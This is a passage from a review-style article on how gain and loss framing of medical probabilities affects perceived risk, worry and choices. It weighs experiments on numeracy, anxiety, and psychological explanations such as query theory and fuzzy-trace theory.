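*Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, an earlier article from the same project, reports that the last database search was on 10 September 2020. Zikmund-Fisher and Ancker warn that new research will make the evidence base out of date.

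Newer experiments have mostly measured something other than perceived probability. *Framing the numerical findings of Cochrane plain language summaries* describes two randomised trials, with biomedical students and with consumers, of the short lay summaries that accompany Cochrane's reviews. People understood the summaries equally well whether the numbers were framed positively or negatively. This doesn't contradict the other results, because a reader can correctly report that 10 in 100 people had a side effect and still have a gloomier impression than someone who read that 90 in 100 did not.

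*The effect of attribute framing on beliefs and attitudes* (2025) reports two online experiments with 750 adults that compared framing for branded and generic medicines. The researchers registered their plans in advance, which helps guard against reporting only the results that worked. They measured people's attitudes to the medicines and how certain they were of those attitudes, so the experiments concern opinions of a product, as do several of the eleven findings on good events.

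### Does skill with numbers protect people?

Numeracy is the ability to understand and use numbers, including percentages and chances. The frame might matter less to people with high numeracy, since they can easily convert one frame into the other. Ancker and colleagues could not divide their findings by numeracy because too few comparable articles had measured it, and the articles that did measure it used different methods. The evidence on this question comes from individual experiments.

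*Dissecting the risky-choice framing effect* (Peters and Levin, 2008) describes a well-known 2006 study that used exam scores rather than medical risks. Peters and other colleagues asked people to rate the performance of five psychology students from −3 (very poor) to +3 (very good). Some read that a student called Emily had got 74% correct, others that she had got 26% incorrect. People rated the students higher in the positive frame, and the difference was larger among less numerate people. This result didn't change after accounting for people's self-reported scores on a college admission test, so the effect of numeracy doesn't seem to be simply an effect of general academic ability.

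Peters and Levin wanted to know why numeracy had made no difference in a study of risky choices. They gave 108 marketing students at the University of Iowa five problems modelled on the disease problem. The students first said which option they preferred, on a scale from 1 (the sure option) to 7 (the gamble), and later rated each option separately. Peters and Levin then compared students who got 10 or 11 questions right on an 11-question numeracy test with those who got between 5 and 9. The averages for the three problems in which the frame affected preferences were:

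| | Less numerate, gain frame | Less numerate, loss frame | More numerate, gain frame | More numerate, loss frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of the sure option (−3 to +3) | 0.73 | −0.54 | 0.35 | −0.05 |
| Preference (1 = sure option, 7 = gamble) | 2.92 | 4.21 | 3.11 | 4.11 |

The less numerate students' ratings of the sure option differed by 1.27 points between frames, while the more numerate students' ratings differed by only 0.40, which was not significant. But when choosing between the options, the more numerate students also moved towards the gamble in the loss frame, by a full point. Numeracy seems to have reduced the effect of framing much more when students judged a single number than when they chose between two options.

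The two groups also seem to have reached their choices differently. The more numerate students' preferences followed almost entirely from their ratings of the two options. Among the less numerate, the frame also had a large effect that their ratings didn't explain.

This study calls for caution because Peters and Levin dropped two of the five problems after finding no framing effect on preferences in them, although the difference in ratings of the sure option remained when they included all five. The students also rated how attractive an option was, not how large a chance seemed.

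In *Health numeracy in Japan*, Okamoto, Kyutoku and colleagues (2012) asked 300 adults to rate the risk of an operation described once by its survival rate and once by its death rate. The sample matched the Japanese population in age, sex and education. The frame significantly changed the ratings of people with lower numeracy scores, but not those of people with high scores. The less numerate group still had a median score of 7 out of 9 on one of the two numeracy tests.

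Okamoto and colleagues write that less numerate people rated the survival version as riskier, the reverse of the usual result. They may have described the difference the wrong way round. Or some people may have reacted to the size of the number, so that a survival rate near 100% looked like a large risk. If so, the less numerate readers made a different mistake from the one framing research usually describes, and a gain frame meant to reassure them would have worried them instead.

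## Does the frame change how a medical risk feels?

A loss frame often makes a bad outcome seem more likely, but there is much less evidence that it makes people more worried. In their review of experiments on single health probabilities, Ancker and colleagues call the effect of framing on how people feel about a probability "unclear", both for bad events such as side effects and for good events such as a vaccine working.

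The eleven findings on good events all measured how large the chance seemed. None measured feelings, such as whether people felt more hopeful after reading about a 90% chance of success than after reading about a 10% chance of failure. Two findings measured feelings about bad events, and neither showed an effect of framing.

The highlights of the article list gain and loss framing among the formats that affect "probability perceptions and feelings", but all the article's significant findings on framing concern perceptions.

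### The two experiments without an effect

One of the two findings comes from an experiment that Farrell and colleagues published in 2001, on people's confidence in the safety of blood for transfusion. The frame changed neither how people felt about the risk nor how large it seemed. People have little reason to feel differently about a risk if its perceived size hasn't changed, so the experiment can't show whether feelings are harder to influence than perceptions.

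The other finding comes from a trial of medicine leaflets. In Webster, Weinman and Rubin (2018), *Positively framed risk information in patient information leaflets reduces side effect reporting*, 203 healthy volunteers in London read a leaflet about a tablet and then took the tablet, which was a placebo. About half read standard side effect information, such as "Common, 1 in 10 people will be affected". The rest read a gain-framed version, such as "Uncommon, 90% of people will not be affected". The trial mainly tested whether the wording changed the symptoms people reported, but Ancker and colleagues also took from it a finding on feelings, which showed no effect.

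This is surprising at first, because the leaflets differed in more than the frame. The standard leaflet called the side effect common and gave the chance as "1 in 10", a format that makes a chance seem larger and worries people more. The other leaflet called the same side effect uncommon and gave the chance as a percentage. The differences in frame, label and number format should all have made the standard leaflet more worrying.

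The volunteers may have had little to worry about, since they were healthy and had agreed to take what they believed was a well-known tablet sold without prescription. If hardly anyone is worried, no wording can reduce the worry much. People reading about the risk of dying in an operation have more to fear, so the trial is a weak guide to how they would react.

Neither experiment found a frame that changed how large a risk seemed without changing feelings, but other ways of presenting a number can do this. Ancker and colleagues report strong evidence that icon arrays showing only the people affected, such as four coloured figures without the other 96, make a chance seem larger than "4 in 100" does but leave feelings unchanged. Conversely, in an experiment by Han and colleagues, adding the population's average risk to a personal estimate strengthened people's feelings about their own risk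 without making it seem larger. Evidence that a frame changes perceived probability is therefore not enough to show that it changes worry.

### Messages that urge people to act

Research on persuasion, which mostly studies messages that urge people to do something (goal framing), gives a much clearer answer. Nabi and colleagues' meta-analysis, *Can Emotions Capture the Elusive Gain-Loss Framing Effect?*, pooled 25 studies with 5,772 people from more than 30 years of this research. Gain frames produced more positive emotion (d = 0.31), and loss frames produced more negative emotion (d = 0.22).

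Both effects are small. If answers follow a bell curve, a d of 0.31 means that a randomly chosen reader of a gain frame would report more positive emotion than a randomly chosen reader of a loss frame about 59 times in 100. The reader of the loss frame would report more negative emotion about 56 times in 100. The effect on positive emotion is larger but less certain, since the significance levels that Nabi and colleagues report imply a plausible range of roughly 0.05 to 0.57 for positive emotion and 0.09 to 0.35 for negative emotion.

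*In COVID-19 health messaging, loss framing increases anxiety...* (Dorison, Coles and colleagues, 2022) reports the largest single experiment. Between April and September 2020, the Psychological Science Accelerator, a network of laboratories that collect data together, recruited 15,929 people in 84 countries, who took part in 48 languages. Everyone read four recommendations adapted from the World Health Organization: stay at home unless going out is necessary, avoid all but essential shops, cover the mouth and nose in public, and isolate after exposure to the virus.

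The frame was in a message above the recommendations. One gain group read "There is so much to gain" and was told that people who practised the four steps could protect themselves and others. The matching loss group read "There is so much to lose" and was told that people who did not could endanger themselves and others. Two more pairs of messages, one emphasising the reader and the other health, were used to check that the results did not depend on a particular phrase. None of the messages contained a number.

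Participants then rated how anxious, afraid and fearful they felt when they considered the recommendations, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). The average was 2.58 in the loss groups and 2.30 in the gain groups, a d of 0.25 with a margin of error from 0.21 to 0.29. The effect hardly varied between countries or between the three wordings. Dorison and colleagues also analysed the anxiety data in 162 defensible ways and found higher anxiety with the loss frame every time. For comparison, they found that people who said they had been exposed to COVID-19 scored 0.20 points higher on anxiety than people who had not, a smaller difference than the 0.28 points between the frames.

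The extra anxiety came with almost no benefit. Intentions to follow the advice differed by 0.03 points on a seven-point scale, and support for government measures barely changed. People in the loss groups were 1.2 percentage points less likely to ask for more information about the virus. But intentions had little room to rise, because the average was already 6.47 out of 7.

Everyone in the experiment read either a gain message or a loss message, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the loss messages made people more anxious or the gain messages calmed them. The message also appeared on the pages where people answered the questions, and some may have reported the level of anxiety they thought it was meant to produce.

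Dorison and colleagues argue that anxiety should count as a harm of loss framing, since other researchers have linked it to heart disease and weaker immunity. Much of that evidence concerns lasting or severe anxiety, and they acknowledge that reading a public health message probably causes much milder anxiety. They showed the message in a single session, so they can't say what would happen to people who saw such messages every day.

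A smaller British project found an effect only when it compared a gain frame with a loss frame. In *Persuasiveness of Public Health Communication During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Stanulewicz-Buckley and Cartwright (2024) first showed 138 people one of two government posters from 2020. One read "If you go out, you can spread it. People will die", and the other "Anyone can get it. Anyone can spread it". Both asked people to stay at home to help save lives. Participants then rated their feelings on the Positive and Negative Affect Schedule (PANAS), which lists ten positive and ten negative emotional adjectives. The two groups' ratings did not differ, but both posters were warnings, so neither gave a clear gain frame.

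In a second study, 158 people saw either the same poster about death or a new version, which said that people would live if the public stayed at home. The poster about death produced significantly more negative emotion. The study found no difference in positive emotion or in people's intention to follow the rules. But with about 80 people per poster, an experiment would detect an effect on positive emotion as large as the one in the meta-analysis only about half the time.

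Messages about exercise produced a similar pattern over a longer period. Carfora, Biella and Catellani (2022), in *Affective components in promoting physical activity*, recruited 250 Italians who exercised less than health guidelines recommend, and 237 completed the study. An app sent four of the five groups a daily message for two weeks, while the fifth group received none. Each of the four groups had its own version of the message:

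| Researchers' name | Content of the message | Type of frame |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | Exercise will improve your fitness | Gain |
| Non-loss | Exercise will stop your fitness from getting worse | Gain |
| Non-gain | Without exercise you will miss an improvement in fitness | Loss |
| Loss | Without exercise something bad will happen to you | Loss |

At the end, participants rated how much fear, anger, anxiety, hope and calm the messages had made them feel. Loss messages caused more fear and anxiety than gain or non-loss messages did. Gain messages caused more hope and calm than loss messages did, and less anger than either version about not exercising.

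The comparison between the non-loss and loss messages is the most informative because both mentioned a bad outcome. People were less frightened when they read that they could avoid harm by exercising than when they read that harm would follow if they did nothing. Mentioning a bad outcome was therefore not enough to produce the stronger reaction.

These emotions were weak, though. On scales from 1 to 7, fear averaged 1.84 in the loss group and 1.43 in the non-loss group, and anxiety averaged 2.09 and 1.70. Each group had fewer than 50 people. Four frames and five emotions give 30 pairs of averages to compare, so one or two of the differences could be due to chance. The overall pattern is more convincing than any single comparison because it matches what Carfora and colleagues predicted for gain and loss messages and what the meta-analysis found.

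### Why a warning may frighten more than a percentage

These results don't contradict the two experiments in the review, because the participants read different kinds of messages. The gain and loss versions of a percentage contain the same facts, but goal-framed messages can include different consequences for people who act and people who don't.

Loss messages might also make readers feel guilty or accused. Those in the 84-country experiment told people that their own failure to act could endanger others, and the British poster linked going out to people dying. A percentage in a leaflet only describes what happens to people who take the drug, so it gives the reader no reason to feel at fault.

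Leaving out the number probably matters as well. "People will die" could mean any number of deaths, whereas most readers of "10 in 100 die" can see that the other 90 survive. A loss-framed percentage therefore includes some reassurance that the poster lacks. If the percentage is very small, the reassurance may be stronger than the threat.

Sample size may also explain the difference. Dorison and colleagues had nearly 8,000 people per frame, enough to detect a d of about 0.05, while Webster and colleagues had about 100. Even if the leaflets had affected worry as strongly as the pandemic messages affected anxiety, a trial that small would probably have missed the effect. It is hard to tell whether message type or sample size explains the difference, because none of these researchers gave one group a warning and another a bare percentage, then asked both the same questions about their feelings.

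### Newer experiments with numbers

At least one newer experiment suggests that switching between a percentage and its complement can change how much people worry, so emotion may not depend entirely on appeals to act. *Same same, but different* (Kube and Riecke, 2023) studied concern about having a medical disease among healthy people, people with major depression and people with somatoform disorders. People with somatoform disorders often worry that they are seriously ill even after doctors have reassured them.

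People were more concerned when they read that the likelihood of having a serious disease was 1% than when they read that the likelihood of not having it was 99%. They were also more concerned by frequencies such as "1 in 100" than by percentages. Participants with somatoform disorders had particular difficulty interpreting low likelihoods. Kube and Riecke suggest that gain-framed percentages could help lower concern.

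The study appeared after the Making Numbers Meaningful search had ended, so the reviewers could not include it. It would have been relevant to their review, because they classify concern as a feeling and the study's messages contained only a number and its complement. Kube, Kelley and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of likelihood framing on side effect expectations and nocebo side effects*, describe earlier effects of framing on concern about medical risks as medium to large, which would make them larger than the average effect of goal-framed messages on emotion.

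"Concern" is ambiguous, so some participants may partly have been judging how likely the disease was, and frames do change perceived probability. This is probably not the whole explanation, because answers about concern closely tracked answers about worry and fear in Riedinger and colleagues' sample. The study is the best evidence so far that a bare number can change how a risk feels. Its result may differ from the leaflet trial's because a serious disease gives people more to worry about than the side effects of an ordinary tablet.

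Kube and colleagues also cite weaker evidence that framing affects concern. They write that people are more concerned by a 1% chance of dying from surgery than by a 99% chance of surviving it, and credit this to McNeil and colleagues. But McNeil and colleagues' lung cancer experiment recorded choices, not concern, and the risk of dying during surgery was 10%.

Kube and colleagues' own online study avoided this problem by asking about expectations directly. In November 2022, they described four fictional medicines to 244 people, each with one side effect. Some read the chance that the side effect would occur, and others the chance that it would not, either as a percentage or as a frequency. They then estimated their own risk of getting the side effect, from 0% to 100%. These are the framing effects, with d calculated from the published test statistics:

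| Medicine | Side effect | Stated chance | Effect of loss frame on expected risk (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza vaccine | Fever | 10% | 0.65 |
| Antidepressant | Palpitations | 1% | 0.56 |
| Painkiller | Dizziness | 0.1% | 0.39 |
| Diarrhoea medicine | Headache | 0.01% | 0.18 (not significant) |

The loss frame raised people's expected risk for three of the four medicines, and the effect was smaller for rarer side effects. The answer scale may account for part of this trend. It accepted only whole percentages, so nobody could enter a risk of 0.1% or 0.01%.

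Expected risk is a perceived probability, not a feeling, but changes in it give a rough idea of how much worry should change. Ferrer and colleagues found correlations of 0.22 to 0.54 between how likely people thought they were to get an illness and how much they feared it. If a frame raises expected risk by 0.56 standard deviations, as it did for the antidepressant, and fear follows expectation as closely as those correlations suggest, fear would rise by about 0.12 standard deviations (0.56 × 0.22) at the low end and about 0.30 (0.56 × 0.54) at the high end.

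Researchers would need about 170 people per frame to have an 80% chance of detecting the larger of these effects, and about 1,000 per frame to have the same chance of detecting the smaller one. An experiment with 100 people per frame could easily find a clear effect on perceived probability and none on worry, even if the frame had changed both.

The calculation assumes that a higher estimate causes more fear, which a correlation doesn't prove. It also leaves out any direct effect of the wording, such as the shock of reading the word "die", so the true effect could be larger.

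Average results may also hide opposite reactions. In *Exploring consumer opinions on the presentation of side‐effects information*, a focus group study of medicine leaflets in Australia, gain-framed side effect figures reduced worry for some people but disconcerted others. One participant felt that the gain frame cancelled out the side effects, because nearly everyone would assume they were among the 99% who were safe.

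Focus groups are too small to show how common each reaction is, and these leaflets also used percentages, which some participants disliked. But if a gain frame calms some readers and makes others suspicious, average worry in an experiment could be similar under both frames even though the wording affected many participants.

### How well do the questions capture a feeling?

Part of the uncertainty comes from how researchers measure feelings. A choice between surgery and radiation has only two possible answers, but worry has no obvious unit of measurement. Researchers can ask one question, such as how concerned a person feels, or combine several. Dorison and colleagues averaged three questions about anxiety, and Carfora and colleagues used three to six questions for each emotion.

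Single questions tend to be less reliable because the answer depends more on how a person reads one word or uses one scale. This makes real effects look smaller. If only half of the variation in answers reflected true differences in worry and the rest were noise, a true d of 0.25 would appear as about 0.18 (0.25 × √0.5), and an experiment would need roughly twice as many people to detect it.

A longer questionnaire can be more precise and still measure the wrong feeling. The PANAS score that Stanulewicz-Buckley and Cartwright used combines ten negative adjectives, so it can rise because people are frightened, ashamed or irritated. In the exercise trial, some messages made people angrier than others, and a single negative score would not distinguish that anger from fear. The difference matters to a doctor because a patient annoyed by a leaflet needs a different response from one afraid of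 an operation.

The questions also often measure feelings about the message instead of feelings about the chance itself. Participants in the exercise trial rated how reading the messages had made them feel, and the British volunteers rated their reactions to a poster. Someone could find a poster upsetting without becoming more worried about catching the virus.

Some people find fractions and percentages unpleasant whatever they describe, so an anxiety question asked straight after a health statistic may measure discomfort with numbers as well as worry about illness. Random assignment should spread these people evenly across the frames, but their discomfort would still add noise. It could also bias the comparison if one frame's figures were harder to read. For example, a 99.99% chance of avoiding a headache may take more effort to understand than a 0.01% chance of getting one.

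Most of the researchers asked about feelings within minutes, sometimes while the message was still in view. Carfora and colleagues waited until the end of two weeks of messages, but they asked participants how the messages had made them feel and didn't follow up later. These methods can detect a brief reaction, but they can't show whether a patient who reads "10 in 100 die" in a clinic is still more worried a week later than one who read "90 in 100 survive". By then, either patient may have worked out the other number, searched for more information or forgotten the exact figure.

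Asking about worry before people read anything would help, because people differ greatly in how anxious they usually are, and these differences can hide a small effect. If worry before and after reading correlated at 0.7, adjusting for the starting level would roughly halve the number of people needed, from about 1,000 per frame to about 500 for an expected effect of 0.12 standard deviations. Even 500 per frame is far more than most trials in this field include.

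The choice of participants also limits the evidence. Reviewers noted in *Presenting Risk Information* that most framing research had been done in laboratories, mainly with undergraduates, and that frames had different effects in clinical settings. Newer experiments on feelings have broader samples but still include few people facing the risk in question. Webster and colleagues recruited healthy volunteers, and Kube and colleagues used fictional medicines. Kube and Riecke recruited patients, but chose them for their psychiatric diagnoses, not because they were waiting to learn whether they had the disease.

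Real patients might react more strongly than volunteers because the outcome matters to them. They might also react less strongly, because they may already be very afraid of the illness or have their own idea of the danger, as the fracture patients of Kalluru and colleagues did. A better test would give patients only one frame for a risk they actually face and ask how worried they are before seeing it, right after and some weeks later.

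## Why does the same number land differently?

The evidence on worry gives only thin support to the popular explanation of framing, that the wording causes an emotion and the emotion determines the choice. Prospect theory explains framing through its value function, but it describes choices that involve risk, so it doesn't explain why people rate beef more highly when a label gives the lean percentage instead of the fat. Psychologists have therefore proposed other explanations. They differ in whether the frame first changes the thoughts that a word calls up, the order in which arguments come to mind, a feeling about the option, or the simple meaning that a reader remembers after forgetting the numbers.

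### Associations with the word

Suppose a surgeon says that 90 in 100 patients survive an operation. According to the valence association account ("valence" means pleasantness or unpleasantness), the word "survive" calls up pleasant thoughts, such as recovering and going home. The patient has these thoughts in mind when judging the operation, so it seems better. The word "die" calls up unpleasant thoughts and makes the same operation seem worse. On this account, the effect can occur even if the patient has no second option to compare and feels no emotion.

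Kühberger reports that most researchers favour this explanation for attribute framing. It predicts that positive words will raise ratings and negative words will lower them, whatever the words describe, even when nobody is in danger. Experiments have found this pattern, which psychologists call the valence-consistent shift. *A good tennis player does not lose matches* describes earlier experiments in which people thought better of a tennis player after reading the percentage of matches won than the percentage lost, and thought beef tasted better when it was described as "75% lean" than as "25% fat". Fear of a bad outcome can't explain these results.

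Associations should also matter less to people who have other knowledge of the thing described. Kühberger cites research by Poor and Isaac in which the framing effect shrank or disappeared once people had tried the product. He takes this as a sign that attribute framing works mainly through thinking rather than feeling. But it may show only that experience outweighs a label, which would fit most accounts of framing.

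### The order of arguments

Query theory, proposed in 2007, holds that people make a choice by asking themselves a series of questions and answering them from memory. They look first for reasons to take one option, then for reasons to take the other. Finding the first set makes the second harder to recall, so people find more reasons for the option they consider first and tend to choose it.

The frame affects which option people consider first. In the gain version of the disease problem, the certainty that 200 people will be saved is attractive, so people begin with arguments for the sure programme. In the loss version, the certainty that 400 people will die repels them, so they begin with arguments for the gamble. If this is right, people should list different arguments under the two frames, and having them consider the options in the opposite order should weaken the framing effect.

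Wall, Crookes and colleagues (2020), in *Risky choice frames shift the structure and emotional valence of internal arguments*, tested both predictions in four online experiments. They raised the number of expected deaths in the disease problem from 600 to 720 to make the proportions harder to work out. In the first and third experiments, participants typed their thoughts one at a time before choosing. They then labelled each thought as an advantage or disadvantage of one of the programmes, or as neither. The researchers counted a disadvantage of the gamble as an argument for the sure programme, and the reverse, and scored the order of the arguments:

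order score = 2 × (median rank of arguments for the gamble − median rank of arguments for the sure programme) / number of arguments

Someone who lists two arguments for the sure programme and then two for the gamble has median ranks of 1.5 and 3.5, so scores 2 × 2 / 4 = 1. The opposite order gives −1.

| | Experiment 1, gain frame | Experiment 1, loss frame | Experiment 3, gain frame | Experiment 3, loss frame |
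|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the sure programme | 71% | 55% | 74% | 44% |
| Average order score | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.45 | 0.01 |
| Arguments for the sure programme minus arguments for the gamble | 1.18 | 0.41 | 1.26 | 0.15 |

People who read the gain frame listed more arguments for the sure programme and listed them earlier. Wall and colleagues estimated that these differences accounted for about 10 of the 16 percentage points of the framing effect in the first experiment and 15 of the 30 in the third.

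This kind of estimate can't show that the arguments caused the choice, because someone who has already settled on the sure programme will naturally write down reasons for it. In their second and fourth experiments, with 534 and 576 people after exclusions, Wall and colleagues therefore told participants which programme to argue for first. In the second experiment, the odds of choosing the sure programme were 5.8 times as high in the gain frame as in the loss frame when participants argued in the order their frame usually produces, but only 2.0 times as high when they argued in the opposite order. In the fourth, the odds ratios were 5.2 and 1.8.

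These results show that the order of arguments affects choices, but they are weaker evidence that the frame affects choices by changing that order. The same figures would appear if the frame and the order were two separate influences. In the second experiment, the gain frame would multiply the odds of choosing the sure programme by about 3.4, and arguing for that programme first would multiply them by about 1.7. Together they give 5.8 (3.4 × 1.7), and in opposition 2.0 (3.4 / 1.7). On that reading, the frame had a larger effect than the order. Wall and colleagues reply that people can't fully suppress the order that a frame suggests, so instructions were unlikely to remove the whole effect. They also think it unlikely that telling people to argue for one programme first hinted that they should choose it, because participants in an earlier experiment ignored the imposed order when they didn't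 want to follow it.

*A meta-analysis of query theory, a psychological process account of framing effects* (Composto, Duncan and colleagues, 2025) pooled results from 27 papers on several kinds of choice and found a similar pattern. The frame changed the order of people's arguments (d = 0.34). Changing that order experimentally cut the frame's effect on choice from d = 0.92 to d = 0.39, so about two-fifths of it remained. Eric Johnson and Elke Weber, who wrote the meta-analysis with two colleagues, helped to develop query theory and worked with Wall on the disease experiments.

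Query theory, unlike most competing theories, allows the same wording to affect people differently. Wall and colleagues cite an experiment in which calling a carbon charge a "tax" instead of an "offset" changed the arguments Republicans listed but not those Democrats listed. By the same reasoning, "90 in 100 survive" might not reassure a patient whose mother survived the operation but never walked again.

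### A feeling in place of a judgement

The affect heuristic is a mental shortcut in which people use a quick good or bad feeling about something in place of a harder judgement, such as how risky it is. In 2001, George Loewenstein and colleagues set out the related idea of "risk as feelings", which distinguishes the emotions people expect to have after the outcome from those they have while deciding, which can influence the choice immediately.

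On this account, a sure gain in the disease problem feels good and a sure loss feels bad. People judge the sure programme by that feeling, and either accept it or choose the gamble instead. Kühberger thinks the feeling attaches mostly to the sure option, because when he and Gradl asked people to rate each option alone, the frame changed ratings of the sure option but had little effect on ratings of the gamble.

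If this account is right, the frame has to change what people feel, and the feeling has to predict what they choose. Wall and colleagues gave the account a good chance in their third experiment by making the disease problem more upsetting, with Ebola as the disease and children as the victims. The gain version included a photograph of a child recovering in a hospital bed, and the loss version included one of a child's coffin being buried. Participants rated 19 emotions, including fear, anger and happiness, before and after choosing. Their emotions changed by similar amounts in both frames, and none of the changes predicted their choice.

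The fourth experiment used the same pictures with more people. This time happiness fell further in the loss version than in the gain version, but still no emotion predicted choice. The two versions differed in their pictures as well as their wording, so the larger fall in happiness is also weak evidence about the effect of wording alone.

Wall and colleagues note that people rated their emotions after choosing, when a brief feeling might have passed, and that a rating of general sadness can't show whether the sure programme or the gamble caused it. They therefore used software to score the emotional tone of the thoughts people had typed while deciding. "Too many will die" scored −1.38, where zero is neutral. People in the gain frame wrote more positively about the sure programme, relative to the gamble, than people in the loss frame did. This difference predicted their choices, but it added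 nothing to the prediction once the analysis included the order and number of their arguments. The score is also a doubtful measure of feeling, because a participant who copies the word "die" from the question gets a negative score even if they aren't upset.

Gosling and Moutier (2017), in *High But Not Low Probability of Gain Elicits a Positive Feeling*, found more support for emotion. In their task, students in Paris received an imaginary €50 and then chose between a sure amount and a gamble on the whole sum. The gain frame described the sure amount as money to keep ("you keep €15") and the loss frame as money to lose ("you lose €35"). A pie chart showed the gamble in exactly the same way in both frames. These are the percentages of the 96 students who gambled on their first choice, before they had seen any other version:

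| Chance of keeping everything | Gain frame | Loss frame |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 29% | 79% |
| 30% | 46% | 42% |

The frame had a very large effect when the chances were good and none when they were poor. The 1992 version of prospect theory predicted that the effect would reverse at low chances, because people give small probabilities too much weight, but this did not happen.

In a second study with 48 students, half rated how they felt about each decision just before making it. In the loss frame, students who felt positive were more likely to gamble, but only when the chance of keeping the money was high. Gosling and Moutier conclude that when the odds are good, people look forward to keeping everything, which makes them more likely to gamble. With poor odds, they have nothing to look forward to, so the framing effect disappears.

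The question was better timed than in Wall and colleagues' experiments, but the students could see both options when they answered. Someone already leaning towards the gamble might have reported feeling good because they had found an option they liked. The ratings also came from only 24 people. Feelings were unrelated to choice in the gain frame, even though the affect heuristic predicts that people choose the sure gain because it feels good.

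Researchers also disagree about how feelings affect risk-taking. Bennett, Fulton and Forbes (2024), in *Chasing emotional losses*, had 329 people and then 524 more play a gambling game in which they rated their mood 56 times. People took more risks when their mood was worse, apparently hoping for a win that would cheer them up. The game didn't vary the frame, and it measured general mood instead of feelings about a particular decision, which may be why the result points the opposite way from the Paris study. The type of emotion matters too. *Fear and anger have opposite effects on risk seeking* reports that these two unpleasant emotions push people in different directions in the gain frame. A patient frightened by a death rate and a patient angered by it could therefore make opposite choices, and a study that measured only how bad they felt would miss this.

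### What brain scans add

Much of the support for the emotional account came from a 2006 brain-imaging experiment. Twenty people in a scanner played a money game like the one Gosling and Moutier later adapted. When they followed the frame, taking the sure amount in the gain frame or gambling in the loss frame, activity rose in the amygdala, a brain region often linked to fear. When they chose against the frame, activity rose in the anterior cingulate cortex, which has a role in effortful control. The researchers inferred that an emotional response pushes people to follow the frame and that deliberate control sometimes overrides it.

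Li, Smith and colleagues repeated the experiment with 143 people in *Reason's Enemy Is Not Emotion* (2017). The participants gambled on 55% of trials in the loss frame and 37% in the gain frame, and the same two regions became active. But amygdala activity does not prove emotion, and many other regions were active when people followed the frame, so the researchers compared the whole pattern of activity with maps that software had built from more than 8,000 published imaging studies. Each map shows the activity typical of studies that use a certain word, such as "emotion", "resting" or "working".

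When people followed the frame, their brain activity looked more like rest than emotion. When they went against it, their brain activity looked like that of people working on a demanding task. On individual trials, people were more likely to follow the frame the more their brain activity resembled rest, but its resemblance to the emotion maps did not predict their choices. People also took slightly longer to choose against the frame, averaging 1.92 seconds compared with 1.75. Li and colleagues conclude that people follow a frame when they make little mental effort. *Neural evidence for description dependent reward processing in the framing effect* describes an earlier scanning study of the disease problem itself, which also found that choosing the sure gain took less effort than choosing the gamble.

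Li and colleagues didn't ask participants about their feelings. They also had to leave out 61 people whose choices varied too little to analyse, including some who always or never gambled. Their maps depend on how earlier researchers described their own results.

People with brain damage provide a more direct test of whether the amygdala causes the effect. Talmi, Hurlemann and colleagues (2010), in *Framing effect following bilateral amygdala lesion*, gave the money game to twin sisters whose amygdalae had been destroyed by a rare inherited disease. The sisters gambled 15 and 18 percentage points more often in the loss frame than in the gain frame, well within the normal range. The average difference among 20 healthy women was 23 points. The sisters gambled more than most of the healthy women in both frames. The disease is present from birth, so other parts of their brains may have taken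 over the amygdala's functions. Emotion also involves more than one brain region. *Orbitofrontal cortex lesions attenuate affective biases in economic decision-making*, a study of twelve patients, reports weaker biases after damage to an area behind the eyes that helps to combine emotion with choice.

Kühberger thinks brain imaging can't yet show which psychological account is right, and the finding about effort supports this view. Li and colleagues' results count against the idea that strong emotion overwhelms reason. But they don't show whether people follow an association or choose after the first few arguments that come to mind, because both take little effort.

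### Keeping the gist and dropping the numbers

Fuzzy-trace theory, which Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd applied to framing in 1991, explains how a frame could influence people who put in little effort and have no strong feelings. It proposes that people store both the exact words and numbers (the verbatim form) and their simple meaning (the gist), and that they prefer to decide from the simplest gist that distinguishes the options.

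In the gain version of the disease problem, people compare the gist of the sure programme, "some people will be saved", with the gist of the gamble, "some people will be saved or nobody will be saved". They choose the sure programme because saving some people is better than possibly saving none. In the loss version, they compare "some people will die" with "some people will die or nobody will die", and they prefer the gamble because it offers a chance that nobody dies. The average outcomes are equal, so they give no reason to prefer either option. As *When Irrational Biases Are Smart* explains, the theory treats the difference between zero and any other number as a difference in kind.

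Prospect theory and fuzzy-trace theory predict different results when part of the gamble is deleted. In prospect theory, an outcome of zero has a value of zero, so deleting the words "a two-thirds probability that nobody will be saved" should make no difference. According to fuzzy-trace theory, deleting them should remove the framing effect, because it takes away the contrast between some and none. Fuzzy-trace theory also predicts that deleting the other half of the gamble, leaving only the zero outcome, should make the effect larger. Kühberger reports that the framing effect disappears when researchers delete the zero outcome.

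That result is strong evidence against relying on prospect theory alone, but it doesn't single out fuzzy-trace theory. Without the words "nobody will be saved", the gamble sounds as positive as the sure programme, so an account based only on pleasant wording makes the same prediction. *The joint effect of framing and defaults on choice behavior* describes one such account, evaluative polarity, in which people choose the option with the more pleasant wording without calculating anything. Kühberger also reports that completing the sure option, as in "200 people saved and 400 people not saved", removes the effect. However, *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, a 2026 replication, reports that the effect remains with complete descriptions, so the missing half of a description can't be the whole explanation.

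Fuzzy-trace theory helps explain a puzzle in the Paris results. The gamble in the disease problem has a one-third chance of success and produces a strong framing effect, but the money game produced none at 30%. Gosling and Moutier point out that the frame changes the wording of the gamble in the disease problem, from "no one will be saved" to "no one will die". The money game's pie chart showed the chances of keeping everything and losing everything in both frames, so the contrast between some and none could not change. But the theory doesn't explain why the money game produced such a large effect at 70%.

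The idea also applies to a single medical figure. A reader may reduce "90 in 100 survive" to "most people survive" and "10 in 100 die" to "some people die". Verbal labels lead many readers to overestimate the risk of side effects, so *Exploring consumer opinions on the presentation of side‐effects information* used gain-framed percentages in a medicine leaflet to convey the gist that most people don't get them.

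If people respond to the gist of a risk number, the frame should matter less when both versions have the same gist. For a side effect with a 0.01% chance, "almost nobody gets it" and "almost everybody avoids it" mean nearly the same thing. In Kube and colleagues' study of fictional medicines, the frame mattered less for the rarer side effects, which fits this prediction, although the coarse answer scale may explain part of that trend.

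### Which account fits which kind of frame?

Valence association best fits attribute framing of medical figures. It applies even when there is only one treatment and one number, with no second option to argue for and no sure outcome to compare with a gamble. It also matches the evidence that, for patients, the frame changes how large a chance seems and how good a treatment looks more reliably than it changes worry. Gist is a useful addition because association alone doesn't depend on the size of the number, so "survive" should help as much at 5 in 100 as at 90 in 100.

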